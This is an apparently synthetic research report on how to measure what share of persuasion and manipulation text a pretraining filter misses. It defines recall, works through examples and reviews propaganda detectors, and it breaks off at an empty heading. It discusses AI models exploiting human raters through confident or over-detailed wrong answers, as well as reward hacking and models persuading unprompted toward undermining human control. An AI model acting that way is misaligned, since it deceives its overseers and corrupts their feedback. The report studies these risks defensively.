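# Measuring how much persuasion and manipulation content a pretraining filter misses

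## What does recall mean for a pretraining filter?

A pretraining filter removes documents from the text on which a developer trains a language model. Its recall is the share of the unwanted text that it catches. Developers filter for quality, privacy and legal compliance, and some also filter for safety, hoping to keep the model from learning what the removed documents contain. Most published work on safety filters concerns biology and weapons. Knowledge of how to persuade and manipulate people is harder to target because it appears in sales copy, fiction, political writing, psychology and advice, and most of those documents have legitimate uses. Any filter aimed at this knowledge will miss some of it, and nobody seems to know what recall such a filter achieves.

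### From web corpus to human raters

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, the corpus, from the tokens before it. Much of the text comes from the web. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the raw data for a recent run of Marin, an open model-building project. The data consisted of 152 datasets with 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, or about 1,350 tokens per document.

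Pretraining data is too large for people to read, so a safety filter relies on a classifier, a program that gives each document a score. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic used one to filter text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the team excluded documents that scored above a chosen threshold from training. A lower threshold removes more of the unwanted text but also more of the harmless text that resembles it.

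Pretraining alone does not produce a useful assistant, so the model is later trained from human feedback. People called raters compare or grade its answers, and the training makes the kinds of answers they approve more likely. If a rater mistakenly accepts a wrong answer because it sounds confident, or because it has so much detail that the rater misses the weak step, the training rewards the confidence and the detail. The result is rater exploitation, in which the model wins approval through raters' errors instead of through better answers. Experiments with human raters have found this effect.

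The hypothesis is that a model trained on less text about persuasion would exploit its raters less. Feedback training mostly strengthens behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. A model with less persuasion knowledge, meaning knowledge of which appeals, framings and pressures change human judgement, would produce fewer exploitative behaviours for the training to strengthen. In a related proposal for future work, Chen and colleagues suggest removing AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), along with documents that encourage such conduct.

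Filtering out persuasion text may not stop a model from learning to manipulate. Later training rewards answers that raters approve of, so a model could learn by trial and error which tone gets a wrong answer accepted, even with no sales manuals in its corpus. A broad filter could also remove much of what people have written about why manipulation is wrong and how to spot it, which later training might have used to correct the habit. Settling the question would take an experiment, and the experimenter would need to know roughly how much persuasion text each model received, which depends on what the filter missed.

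### A worked example

Target text is text that the filter should remove. In this report, that means text that teaches or shows how to persuade or manipulate people, under some stated definition. Flagged documents are the ones the filter removes, and passed documents are the ones it lets into training. Suppose that a corpus holds 10 million documents, that the filter flags 500,000 of them, and that somebody knows whether each document contains target text, which in practice nobody does.

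| | Target text | Other text | All documents | Target text as a share of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 | 60% (precision) |
| Passed | 95,000 (residual) | 9,405,000 | 9,500,000 | 1% (elusion rate) |
| Whole corpus | 395,000 | 9,605,000 | 10,000,000 | 3.95% (prevalence) |
| Flagged as a share of the column | 76% (recall) | 2.1% | 5% | |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are target text, here 300,000 out of 500,000, or 60%. The other 200,000 are false alarms, such as consumer warnings about sales tricks. Recall is the share of all target text in the corpus that the filter flags, here 300,000 out of 395,000, or about 76%. Prevalence is the share of the whole corpus that is target text, and the elusion rate is the share of documents the filter passes that are target text. The residual is the target text left in the corpus after filtering,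 here 95,000 documents.

One can also count the residual in tokens instead of documents, and the results can differ considerably. When Held and the Marin team deduplicated their corpus, they removed 2.33 billion documents, an eighth of the total, but only 2.13 trillion tokens, about a twelfth. A persuasion filter that caught short advertisements and missed whole novels would have much higher recall measured in documents than in tokens.

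Accuracy, the share of all documents that a classifier sorts correctly, is useless for measuring how much target text a filter misses. The filter in the table sorts 9,705,000 documents correctly, an accuracy of 97.05%, but a filter that removes nothing would score 96.05%, because 96.05% of the corpus is harmless. Accuracy can also rank filters in the wrong order. A filter that flags only 150,000 documents, all of them target text, is more accurate than the filter in the table (97.55%) but has half its recall (38%).

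The elusion rate misleads in a different way, because a small share of the passed documents can be a large share of the target text. Here the rate is 1%, but passed documents outnumber flagged ones by 19 to 1, so that 1% comes to 95,000 documents, or 24% of all target documents. The elusion rate is better compared with prevalence before filtering, which was 3.95%. By that comparison, the filter cut the concentration of target text to about a quarter of what it was. With the same proportions, filtering the roughly 16.4 billion documents left in the Marin corpus after deduplication would still let through about 156 million target documents.

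These definitions apply to any target, including persuasion, but the numbers from biology don't carry over. The same classifier, which catches 76% of target text and wrongly flags 2.1% of everything else, would still have 76% recall on a corpus where target text is ten times rarer. Its precision would fall from 60% to about 13%, because true hits would drop to 30,000 while the number of false alarms would hardly change. Persuasive writing is surely far more common on the web than text about weapons, which helps a persuasion filter's precision but doesn't change its recall. It also means that a filter with the same recall misses much more text.

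### Why recall is harder to measure than precision

An auditor can estimate precision by reading 1,000 flagged documents drawn at random. In the worked example, about 600 of them will be target text, which is enough for a good estimate. Estimating recall also requires sampling the documents the filter passed, and 1,000 of those will include only about ten that are target text. The recall estimate therefore depends on very few documents.

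A short formula shows how much hangs on that handful. Write F for the number of flagged documents, U for the number passed, p for precision and e for the elusion rate:

recall = pF / (pF + eU)

The filter's logs give F and U exactly, and a modest sample is enough to estimate p. Only e is hard to estimate precisely enough. With ten target documents in the sample of 1,000, the estimated elusion rate is 1% and estimated recall is 76%. With five, estimated recall would be 86%, and with twenty it would be 61%.

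The classifier's scores offer limited help in finding missed documents, because those documents scored too low to be flagged. In some pipelines, most documents never receive a score. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) ran a keyword search before the classifier, and the 91.58% of pretraining documents with too few listed terms went into training without further review. A keyword search is a reasonable first step when the target has a technical vocabulary, as the study of pathogens does, but a letter that pressures a grandmother into sending money may contain no unusual words for the search to match.

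Developers also have a practical reason to look at precision first. The flagged documents are a comparatively small set, and false alarms among them keep useful knowledge out of the model. Chen and colleagues read samples of what their filter had flagged and found that they matched the weapons information they wanted to remove. They don't report reading samples of the documents that passed, so their check provides evidence about precision but not about recall.

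### What developers disclose about their filters

Safety filtering is now common practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that methods that limit what a model knows or can do, including data filtering, are common for language models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, call data filtering one of the most common safeguards for language models with downloadable weights.

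The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a post that followed the model releases of summer 2025, names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta as developers that had reported work on filtering. But it says the details of their methods, their evaluations and the filters' effectiveness, which would include error rates, "are not publicly known". *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI about the O'Brien paper it co-wrote, makes a similar complaint and adds that no provider had described how much data it removed.

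The disclosures of 2026 add little to that picture. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had filtered the corpus of its gpt-oss models with the weapons filters built for GPT-4o. For GPT-5 it named its Moderation API, which classifies content, and unspecified "safety classifiers". A year later, the training data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it mentions is to reduce personal information. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the European Union's AI Act requires, gives a little more detail. It puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens and mentions "safety filtering" of public datasets. It also lists keyword rules, hash-matching (comparison with fingerprints of known files) and model-based classifiers as possible measures against illegal content.

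Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also gives more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and describes the removal of illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic mentions "deduplication and classification". The start-up Reflection AI is more open about what it has yet to do. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the company filtered a 23.8-trillion-token corpus for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and is leaving detection tailored to individual harms to future training runs.

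None of these descriptions gives a precision, recall or elusion rate, and none mentions persuasion. The European form gives little reason to include either, because it calls for a general description of measures against illegal content, and most persuasive writing is legal. Chen and colleagues did publish F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for their experimental weapons classifiers, but they measured them on documents that a language model had written.

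The numbers that developers do publish tend to describe the finished model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the later stages of training for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. A test version without these measures scored 90.5% on finding and exploiting software flaws, and the released version scored 81.0%, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. These scores are useful to a developer, but they don't measure the filter's recall. The released version's 81.0% could come from hacking text that the filter missed or from general programming skill that no hacking filter would remove, and these would need quite different remedies.

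Persuasion has mostly been controlled by means other than data filtering. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI moved persuasion risks out of its main risk framework and instead named its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Data filtering is not on this list, though OpenAI did not present the list as complete.

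### What nobody has tested

Nobody appears to have published a persuasion filter with measured recall, or a test of how such a filter affects rater exploitation. Searches of preprints and the wider web up to December 2026 found neither, although companies may have unpublished results.

The nearest experiments add persuasion text to a model's training. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on examples of benign persuasion, then tested how often it tried to persuade people unprompted. The rate rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 25% to 33% on topics that involve undermining human control, although the training examples contained nothing harmful. It changed little on controversial claims, where it was already 78%. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) measures the effect on people's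 attitudes. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of claims and arguments increased its effect on attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. A further round of preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, did not increase the average effect.

Both results make the filtering hypothesis more plausible, since they show that persuasion text can change how much a model persuades and how well. But both models had already been through ordinary pretraining, with whatever persuasive writing their corpora contained, so the results don't show what happens when that text is missing from the start. A few thousand concentrated examples late in training may mainly bring out what the models had already learned. Neither experiment involved raters who were trying to judge whether an answer was correct.

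*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer in method. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding documents about good behaviour cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and the effect weakened but persisted through later training. So the mix of pretraining text can have a lasting effect on a model's behaviour, at least when the text describes how AI systems behave. Persuasion text is mostly about people, so a model would have to generalize from it to its own dealings with raters. The researchers also had the advantage of knowing how many documents they added, whereas researchers who filter know how many they removed but can only estimate how much target text is left.

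## Which texts count as persuasion and manipulation content?

Measuring a filter's recall requires first defining what it should remove. For pathogens or explosives, the definition depends mostly on subject matter, but persuasion can be about anything. A page that pressures its reader may be promoting kitchen knives, a mortgage or a religion. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages by topic and by format, which covers style, intent and venue, and found that knowing one reveals little about the other. The overlap was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). When they used an algorithm to group pages by similarity, the groups matched topic (0.46) much more closely than format (0.13). Persuasion is more like a format than a topic, so a list of subjects or technical terms would find only a small part of the target content, mainly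 manuals and textbooks about persuasion.

### Explaining, using and depicting

Text that teaches or shows how to persuade people could mean at least three things. A sales manual or a psychology chapter explains techniques. An advertisement or a campaign speech uses them on its audience. A novel about a swindler shows one character using them on another, and what happens next. The table labels six invented passages under each of these definitions.

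| Invented passage | Explains a technique | Uses one on its audience | Depicts one and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales manual: "Show them the dearest model first. The next one will feel cheap." | Yes | No | No |
| Psychology chapter: "Shoppers who had accepted a free sample bought more often." | Yes | No | Arguable |
| Advice column: "If your brother refuses, remind him who paid his rent last year." | Yes | No | No |
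| Advertisement: "Two rooms left at this price. Nineteen people are looking right now." | No | Yes | No |
| Campaign speech: "They closed your hospital. Your school is next." | No | Yes | No |
| Novel: "He let slip that the colonel had already invested. By supper the widow had signed." | No | No | Yes |

Someone who labels by explanation and someone who labels by use would disagree about five of the six passages and agree only that the novel is harmless.

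The choice of which texts count can change a filter's recall by a factor of six or more. Suppose a corpus of 10 million documents has 100,000 that explain techniques, 2 million that use them and 400,000 that depict them, with no overlap. A filter trained mostly on manuals flags 500,000 documents, of which 80,000 explain techniques, 200,000 use them and 20,000 depict them.

| Definition of target text | Target documents in the corpus | Target documents flagged | Recall | Precision |
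|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | 100,000 | 80,000 | 80% | 16% |
| Explains or uses | 2,100,000 | 280,000 | 13% | 56% |
| Explains, uses or depicts | 2,500,000 | 300,000 | 12% | 60% |

The filter flags the same documents in every row, so a developer could report high recall by choosing the narrow definition or high precision by choosing the broad one.

There is little direct evidence about which of these texts would teach a model to exploit raters. What there is comes from the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, in which researchers trained models on persuasive messages, not on manuals. Manuals may matter too, since they state outright what a model would otherwise have to infer from thousands of advertisements. Fiction can also show how the other person reacts. A novel may include the widow's doubts, the swindler's second attempt and the signature, whereas most advertisements don't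 record whether anybody booked the room. Nobody seems to have compared the three as training data. Until somebody does, an audit would do best to count all three and label them separately, so that it can report recall for each.

### How large the target becomes

*Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much web text uses persuasion. It uses the English part of HPLT v2, a large open collection of web text in which a classifier had sorted documents by register, the kind of text that goes with a particular situation. Informational persuasion, which covers advertisements and commercial sites, came to 421 billion tokens, and opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, came to 416 billion. Together they make up about 29% of the 2,849 billion tokens in the nine main registers.

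That share is only approximate, because a document can have several register labels or none. Burchell and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, counted English documents instead of tokens. They found that 10.8% were labelled only as informational persuasion, 5.4% only as opinion, and 23.6% had more than one label. So between 16% and 40% of documents belong to at least one of the two registers, if the classifier's labels are correct. The classifier is often wrong, and its F1 score is 77% on the languages it was trained on. Myntti and colleagues used a version of the corpus from before the last round of cleaning, so the two counts may not cover exactly the same documents.

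Neither register matches the target text exactly. A shop page that lists the dimensions of a screw may count as informational persuasion without containing any technique, and plenty of persuasion happens in forum threads, blogs and news. Even so, the counts suggest that a filter aimed at the use of persuasion would have to remove a large fraction of the web. The effect on a model's performance would probably depend on which register was removed. Myntti and colleagues trained small models on one register at a time and tested their general knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on informational persuasion was among the weaker ones, while the model trained on opinion had the fourth-best average. Training on a single register isn't the same as removing it from a mixture, but the result suggests that removing advertisements would hurt performance less than removing opinion.

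Counting individual techniques brings in even more text. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) annotates 222 documents using a list of 25 techniques in six groups.

| Group | What the writer does | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Targets a person or group instead of the topic | Name-calling, guilt by association, casting doubt, appeal to hypocrisy, questioning the reputation |
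| Justification | Supports a statement with an appeal | Flag-waving, appeals to authority, popularity, fear or prejudice, and values |
| Distraction | Draws attention away from the main topic | Straw man, whataboutism, red herring, appeal to pity |
| Simplification | Leaves out causes, consequences or choices | Causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma, false equivalence |
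| Call | Urges the reader to act or think in a certain way | Slogans, conversation killers, appeal to time |
| Manipulative wording | Chooses words for their emotional effect | Loaded language, obfuscation, exaggeration or minimisation, repetition |

At least one technique appeared in 50.0% of sentences in the Bulgarian parliamentary debates, 46.3% in the Polish ones and 58.7% in Russian posts on Telegram. The average document contained between 13 and 40 such sentences, depending on the language. Piskorski and colleagues deliberately chose controversial topics and warn that the texts are not representative, so these shares can't be used to estimate the share on the web, where most pages surely use these techniques much less.

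But most documents can count even if few sentences contain a technique. If 2% of sentences on ordinary pages contained one, scattered at random, a page of 60 sentences, about as long as the average Bulgarian transcript, would have a 70% chance of containing at least one technique. In practice such sentences cluster, which lowers the figure, but a rule that treats any document with a single technique as target text would still include a large part of any corpus.

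The list also has gaps because it came from research on propaganda in the news. It suits a campaign speech better than a private letter, and it has no entry for flattery or for the confident tone and excessive detail that can mislead a rater.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

One way to narrow the category is to exclude honest argument. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (Kong, 2025) describes a standard distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion works through reason, evidence and sound argument. Manipulation influences a decision intentionally and covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how the person decides, often through mental shortcuts that the person doesn't notice. The European Union's AI Act, as Kong quotes it, also considers consequences, banning AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques where these materially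 distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

These definitions are reasonable for judging a person or a product, but they are hard to apply to a web page. The advertisement saying that a hotel has two rooms left is useful information if it's true, but a lie meant to hurry the reader if the hotel has fifty. Neither an annotator nor a classifier can tell which from the page. Intent, secrecy and harm usually can't be determined from the text either. In 2025, Kong found no dataset with labels for rational persuasion and manipulation, and planned to build one with about 1,000 online comments of each kind. The list of 25 techniques partly avoids the problem, since appeals to genuine and false experts get the same label if the writer relies on the expert's standing.

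Raters can also be fooled by text that looks like rational persuasion, as when they accept a wrong answer because it seems thorough. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures 15 dimensions of persuasive language, including evidence, logic, politeness and style as well as emotion and urgency. Statistics and named sources raise a text's score for evidence whether or not they are accurate, and hedging lowers its score for authority. The paper also cites research suggesting that readers with little at stake may treat the number of supporting points as a sign of a strong argument, and a tired rater could easily do the same.

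A filter aimed only at manipulation would miss text that teaches these habits, but one aimed at everything in the index would remove encyclopaedias, court judgments and most competent prose. No definition avoids both problems. A persuasion filter could target text that explains or depicts how people influence others, and text whose main purpose is to influence its reader. It should probably leave ordinary evidence and clear writing alone, even where they could mislead a rater. A model trained on the filtered corpus would still learn that detailed answers sound convincing, and an experiment would have to allow for that.

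### Warnings, criticism and research

Another invented passage reads, "The caller will say your grandson is in jail and beg you not to tell his parents. Hang up." It is a warning, but a reader could use it to commit the fraud. It is target text under the explaining definition, yet most people would want a model to learn from it. Texts like this are hard negatives, meaning that the filter should keep them even though they resemble the target. Criticism of advertising, court reports about fraud and research on gullibility raise the same difficulty.

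Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and older moderation systems often confused the two. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave language models hateful or false statements, along with replies that quoted or referred to such statements in order to rebut them. GPT-4 had the lowest average error of the models they tested, but it still misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 23% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Newer models probably do better. But a developer who has to score billions of documents will usually want a small, cheap classifier, and small classifiers are more likely to react to a text's wording than to its purpose.

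One remedy is to label discussion separately. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) classified web pages as safe, topical (discussing a harm) or toxic (promoting it), for five kinds of harm, including hate, illegal activity and self-harm. In Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, 4.1% of pages promoted at least one of these harms and 3.4% only discussed one. The corresponding figures were 2.1% and 6.8% in C4, and 3.9% and 10.6% in FineWeb, two corpora that others had cleaned for training. In the cleaned corpora, discussion outnumbered promotion by about three to one, so a filter that couldn't tell them apart would target roughly four times as many pages as one that targeted only promotion. Most of the paper's classifier's false alarms were pages that only reported an incident.

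Common Crawl also contained a larger share of shopping sites than C4 and FineWeb, whose quality filters remove many of them. A persuasion audit should therefore sample the corpus just before the safety filter runs, because a sample of the raw web would contain far more advertising than the safety filter processes.

The distinction between topical and toxic text only partly fits persuasion, because it depends on the writer's intent, and what a model could learn from the text also matters here. A neutral study of which telephone scripts raise the most donations promotes nothing, but it may teach a model more than a hundred crude advertisements would. An audit therefore needs to record whether each text teaches a technique and whether it helps the reader resist or judge that technique. If the developer decides to keep texts that warn readers about a technique, the filter hasn't missed them,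 and they don't belong in the recall calculation. They still teach the model about persuasion, so anyone running an experiment should report how many there are.

### Documents, passages and tokens

Recall also depends on what the auditor counts. Suppose a small corpus contains 99 advertisements of 500 tokens each and a 120,000-token novel, in which one 400-token page shows exactly how a swindler wins a widow's trust. The filter catches every advertisement but misses the novel.

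If each document with any target text counts once, recall is 99%. If all the tokens in those documents count, recall is 29%, because the novel is more than twice as long as all the advertisements together. If only the tokens in the persuasive passages count, recall is 99% again. If a document counts only when persuasion is its main purpose, the novel isn't target text, so recall is 100% even though the page about the widow stays in the corpus. None of these figures reflects the possibility that the model learns more from this one page than from all the advertisements. To reflect that, recall would have to weight each text by its effect on the model.

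Removing the novel would also delete 120,000 tokens to get rid of 400, or 300 tokens for every one targeted. Removing single passages, or single tokens as some filters do, would delete less text, but the rest of the story may still reveal what the swindler did.

The classifier may never process the page in question. The one Mendu and colleagues built takes up to 1,024 tokens at a time, less than 1% of this novel. The one Wettig and colleagues used to sort web pages takes up to 8,192, or about 7%. A developer can split long documents into pieces and use the highest score, as Mendu and colleagues did with 500-character pieces when they tested an older moderation tool. But the novel would make nearly a thousand such pieces. If each piece had even a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the filter would flag almost every novel of that length, whether or not it contained a swindler.

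Short passages also have a weakness, because annotators can't recognize some techniques without context. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues found straw men and changes of subject especially hard for annotators to spot, since the reader has to remember what somebody said earlier. A practical compromise is to label passages of a few hundred tokens, let the annotator read what comes before, and calculate the document and token figures from the passage labels. This keeps detail that a single label on a whole novel would lose, such as which passages contain the technique.

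### Rules to write before labelling

An auditor who settles these questions after seeing what the filter missed can nearly always find a definition that makes the filter look good. The rules therefore have to exist in writing before anybody labels a document. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), in *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, offer a useful model, with guidelines that grew out of labelling about 1,000 documents in six languages. Theirs was a different task, since they chose news articles rich in persuasion and wanted examples of each technique, whereas an audit wants to know how much target text remains. Some of their rules carry over, and others need changing. An audit of a persuasion filter would have to fix at least the following:

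1. Which of explaining, using and depicting count as target text, with examples of each and of texts that just fail to qualify. The annotators in 2023 often went by the name of a technique instead of its definition, and labelled anything that seemed simplified as "simplification".
2. What happens to warnings, criticism, news reports and research. Each needs a label of its own, even if the developer means to keep all of them.
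3. Whether truth matters. The 2023 guidelines rule out fact-checking and outside knowledge, so a true claim can still contain a technique. That rule suits an audit as well, because the filter has only the text to go on.
4. The length of a passage, how much of the surrounding text the annotator may read, and how much target text makes a whole document count.
5. What to do in case of doubt. The 2023 guidelines tell annotators to leave doubtful text unlabelled, which keeps a training set clean but makes a filter look better than it is. Suppose that a sample of 1,000 passed documents contains ten clear cases and fifteen doubtful ones. In the worked example from the previous section, counting only the clear cases gives a recall of 76%. Counting the doubtful ones too gives 56%, if precision stays the same. A separate label for doubtful cases lets the auditor report both.
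6. How to treat copies. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues sorted the labelled fragments alphabetically to find near-identical text with different labels, and an audit can do the same.
7. What the annotators know about the filter. They shouldn't see its score or its decision, since either could influence a close call.

The rules will need a trial. In 2023 each new annotator began with an article that contained three examples of every technique, then discussed the mistakes with the team. An audit's trial set should also include warnings, product pages without pressure, and a long story with one relevant scene. The auditor can safely change the rules at this stage if the trial documents stay out of the final sample and the auditor then labels the whole sample under the final version.

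## How well do existing classifiers recognise persuasion and manipulation?

The detectors closest to a persuasion filter are ones that researchers built for other purposes, such as helping journalists spot propaganda or studying manipulation in conversation. In published tests, language models usually notice when a news passage contains some persuasion technique, but they also flag many passages that contain none. They are much worse at identifying which technique a passage uses. Almost no one has tested them on the fiction, advice and sales copy that a pretraining filter would have to sort.

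### Naming the technique

Most of this research tests how well a program names the techniques in a text and reports the result as an F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR / (P + R), and it is low if either is low. Results for multiple techniques can be combined in two ways. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so common techniques such as loaded language dominate the score. Macro F1 averages the techniques' individual F1 scores, so a technique with ten examples counts as much as one with a thousand.

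*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster et al., 2026) describes a tool for journalists that includes a classifier for 23 persuasion techniques. The classifier has a macro F1 of 23.7% and a micro F1 of 41.8%, averaged over nine languages, three of which were not in its training data. The gap means it does much worse on rare techniques than on common ones. *Spotting Persuasion* (Meguellati, Civelli et al., 2025) reports almost the same scores on English news (21.8% and 40.6%) for a small model trained on machine-translated French articles.

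Scores on the Slavic corpus of debates and Telegram posts are no better. Piskorski and colleagues trained a small model for each language to find the 25 techniques in single sentences. Macro F1 was 24% for Bulgarian, 23% for Polish and 7% for Russian, which had the least training data. They also gave five general-purpose language models the easier task of choosing among the six groups of techniques, without any examples. Micro F1 ranged from 25% to 40%. When the models answered yes or no for one group at a time, they scored highest on attacks on reputation (up to 56%) and never above 28% on distraction. The researchers present all of these results as baselines.

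An F1 score alone doesn't show how much a detector misses, but *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) reports precision and recall separately. It tested 17 language models on whole news articles, averaging 875 tokens, by asking which of 14 propaganda techniques each article contained. The table shows five of the results, and its last row shows what a program would score by marking every technique as present in every article.

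| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 78% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 66% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1, asked to explain its answers | 37% | 95% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on the task | 72% | 45% | 55% |
| Every technique ticked for every article | 34% | 100% | 51% |

The last row is calculated from the error rates published for GPT-4o, which imply that the average article contained about a third of the 14 techniques. It is a useful comparison for GPT-4.1's recall of 95%, because that model marked, on average, nearly nine in ten of the techniques as present in each article. The two Gemini models have almost the same F1, but one misses 22% of the techniques and the other 34%, a difference that matters a great deal for a filter. Creanga and colleagues call these F1 scores macro F1, but they are micro F1, because they follow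 directly from the pooled precision and recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for the 14 techniques average only 52%, ranging from 94% for loaded language to 18% for appeals to popularity.

Finding the exact words that contain propaganda is harder still. In *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation*, Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar (2026) had annotators label 3,922 passages in 1,266 Indian news articles, using a list of 20 propaganda techniques. With a plain prompt, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a precision of 32% and a recall of 27%, counting partial overlaps as partly correct. Showing the model examples of reasoning that had worked on other articles raised these to 35% and 45% in one configuration. The passages it missed were mainly subtle, implicit or sarcastic.

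These scores understate how well the detectors would work as filters, because a filter doesn't need to identify the technique. If a detector labels an insult "loaded language" when the annotators labelled it "name-calling", a technique score counts one miss and one false alarm, but a filter would still remove the text.

### Detecting any technique at all

In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested whether four language models could recognise persuasion in English passages from news articles, diplomats' posts on X, and arguments on a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Each set had 500 passages labelled persuasive and 500 labelled non-persuasive. The models answered yes or no, with instructions to answer no when in doubt.

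The paper gives only F1 scores, but recall can be calculated from them because each set of tests reused the same 500 non-persuasive passages. A classifier's number of false alarms therefore stayed constant while the persuasive passages changed. On news-based passages that language models had written freely, GPT-4.1 Mini's F1 reached 89.69% for three of the four models that wrote them, which is the score for catching all 500 persuasive passages with 115 false alarms. With the same 115 false alarms, its F1 of 73.98% on human-written news means it caught 361 of the 500, a recall of 72%. The table applies this method to two of the classifiers.

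| Human-written passages | Model | F1 | Precision | Recall | Non-persuasive passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-4.1 Mini | 74% | 76% | 72% | 23% |
| News | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 66% | 89% | 46% |
| Diplomats' posts | GPT-4.1 Mini | 76% | 72% | 80% | 31% |
| Diplomats' posts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 62% | 97% | 60% |
| Reddit arguments | GPT-4.1 Mini | 62% | 50% | 81% | 80% |
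| Reddit arguments | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 51% | 98% | 95% |

Gemini's F1 on Reddit was 67%, the same as flagging every passage would score on these balanced samples. But the problem may be the Reddit labels. Gong and colleagues list this dataset among those that record whether people reported changing their minds, so many of the "non-persuasive" passages are probably arguments that failed. A filter for attempts to persuade should flag those too.

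The news and diplomacy results are more informative. Recall is respectable at 72% to 97%, far better than expected from the technique scores, but the models also flag between 23% and 60% of the passages they should leave alone.

Recall drops when the persuasion is less obvious. Modzelewski and colleagues had language models rewrite the persuasive passages to make the persuasion harder to detect. By the same calculation, GPT-4.1 Mini's recall on news fell from 72% to 31%, and Gemini's from 89% to 71%. If subtle persuasion also works best on raters, a filter like this would miss some of the text that is most important to remove.

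### Manipulation in dialogue

What a model does to a rater may be closer to manipulation between people than to propaganda. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 220 dialogues from the reality show *Survivor*. Half of the dialogues contained manipulation, which annotators sorted into 11 types, such as denial, intimidation and playing the victim. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o had a precision of 19% to 31% and a recall of 20% to 32%, while Llama had a precision of 9% to 23% and a recall of 26% to 37%. These scores are for naming the type of manipulation, so they probably understate how often the models recognised that a dialogue was manipulative.

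A second test, on film dialogue, gave a much worse result, but it is probably wrong. GPT-4o's recall was between 1% and 4% for the label "Persuasion or Seduction", which covers using charm, emotion or reasoning to lower someone's defences. No type of manipulation in the same table has a recall above 14%, yet the paper gives GPT-4o an overall recall of 53% to 62% on the same test set. An average can't be higher than every figure that goes into it, so the tables conflict unless the overall figure also counts dialogues without manipulation. Some rows also have an F1 higher than both precision and recall, which is impossible for an ordinary F1 score. Llama, a much weaker model, has a recall of 15% to 47% for the same label. Until someone repeats the test, the 1% to 4% figure isn't good evidence that language models overlook persuasion in dialogue.

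*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), a study of how chatbots persuade people in everyday conversations, tested some newer models. In early trials, GPT-5 mini found techniques more often than the expert annotators did, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found them less often. The researchers then asked for up to three techniques per turn and counted a label as correct if either expert had used it. By that standard, 58% of the best Gemini setup's labels were correct for chatbot replies and 61% for Reddit comments written by people. These figures measure precision, so they don't show how many techniques the model missed.

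There seem to be no available results for models released in 2026, even in papers from this autumn. The strongest current models would probably score higher, since newer models generally beat older ones in the comparison by Creanga and colleagues. It is hard to guess how much higher, partly because annotators often disagree about the labels.

### From one genre to another

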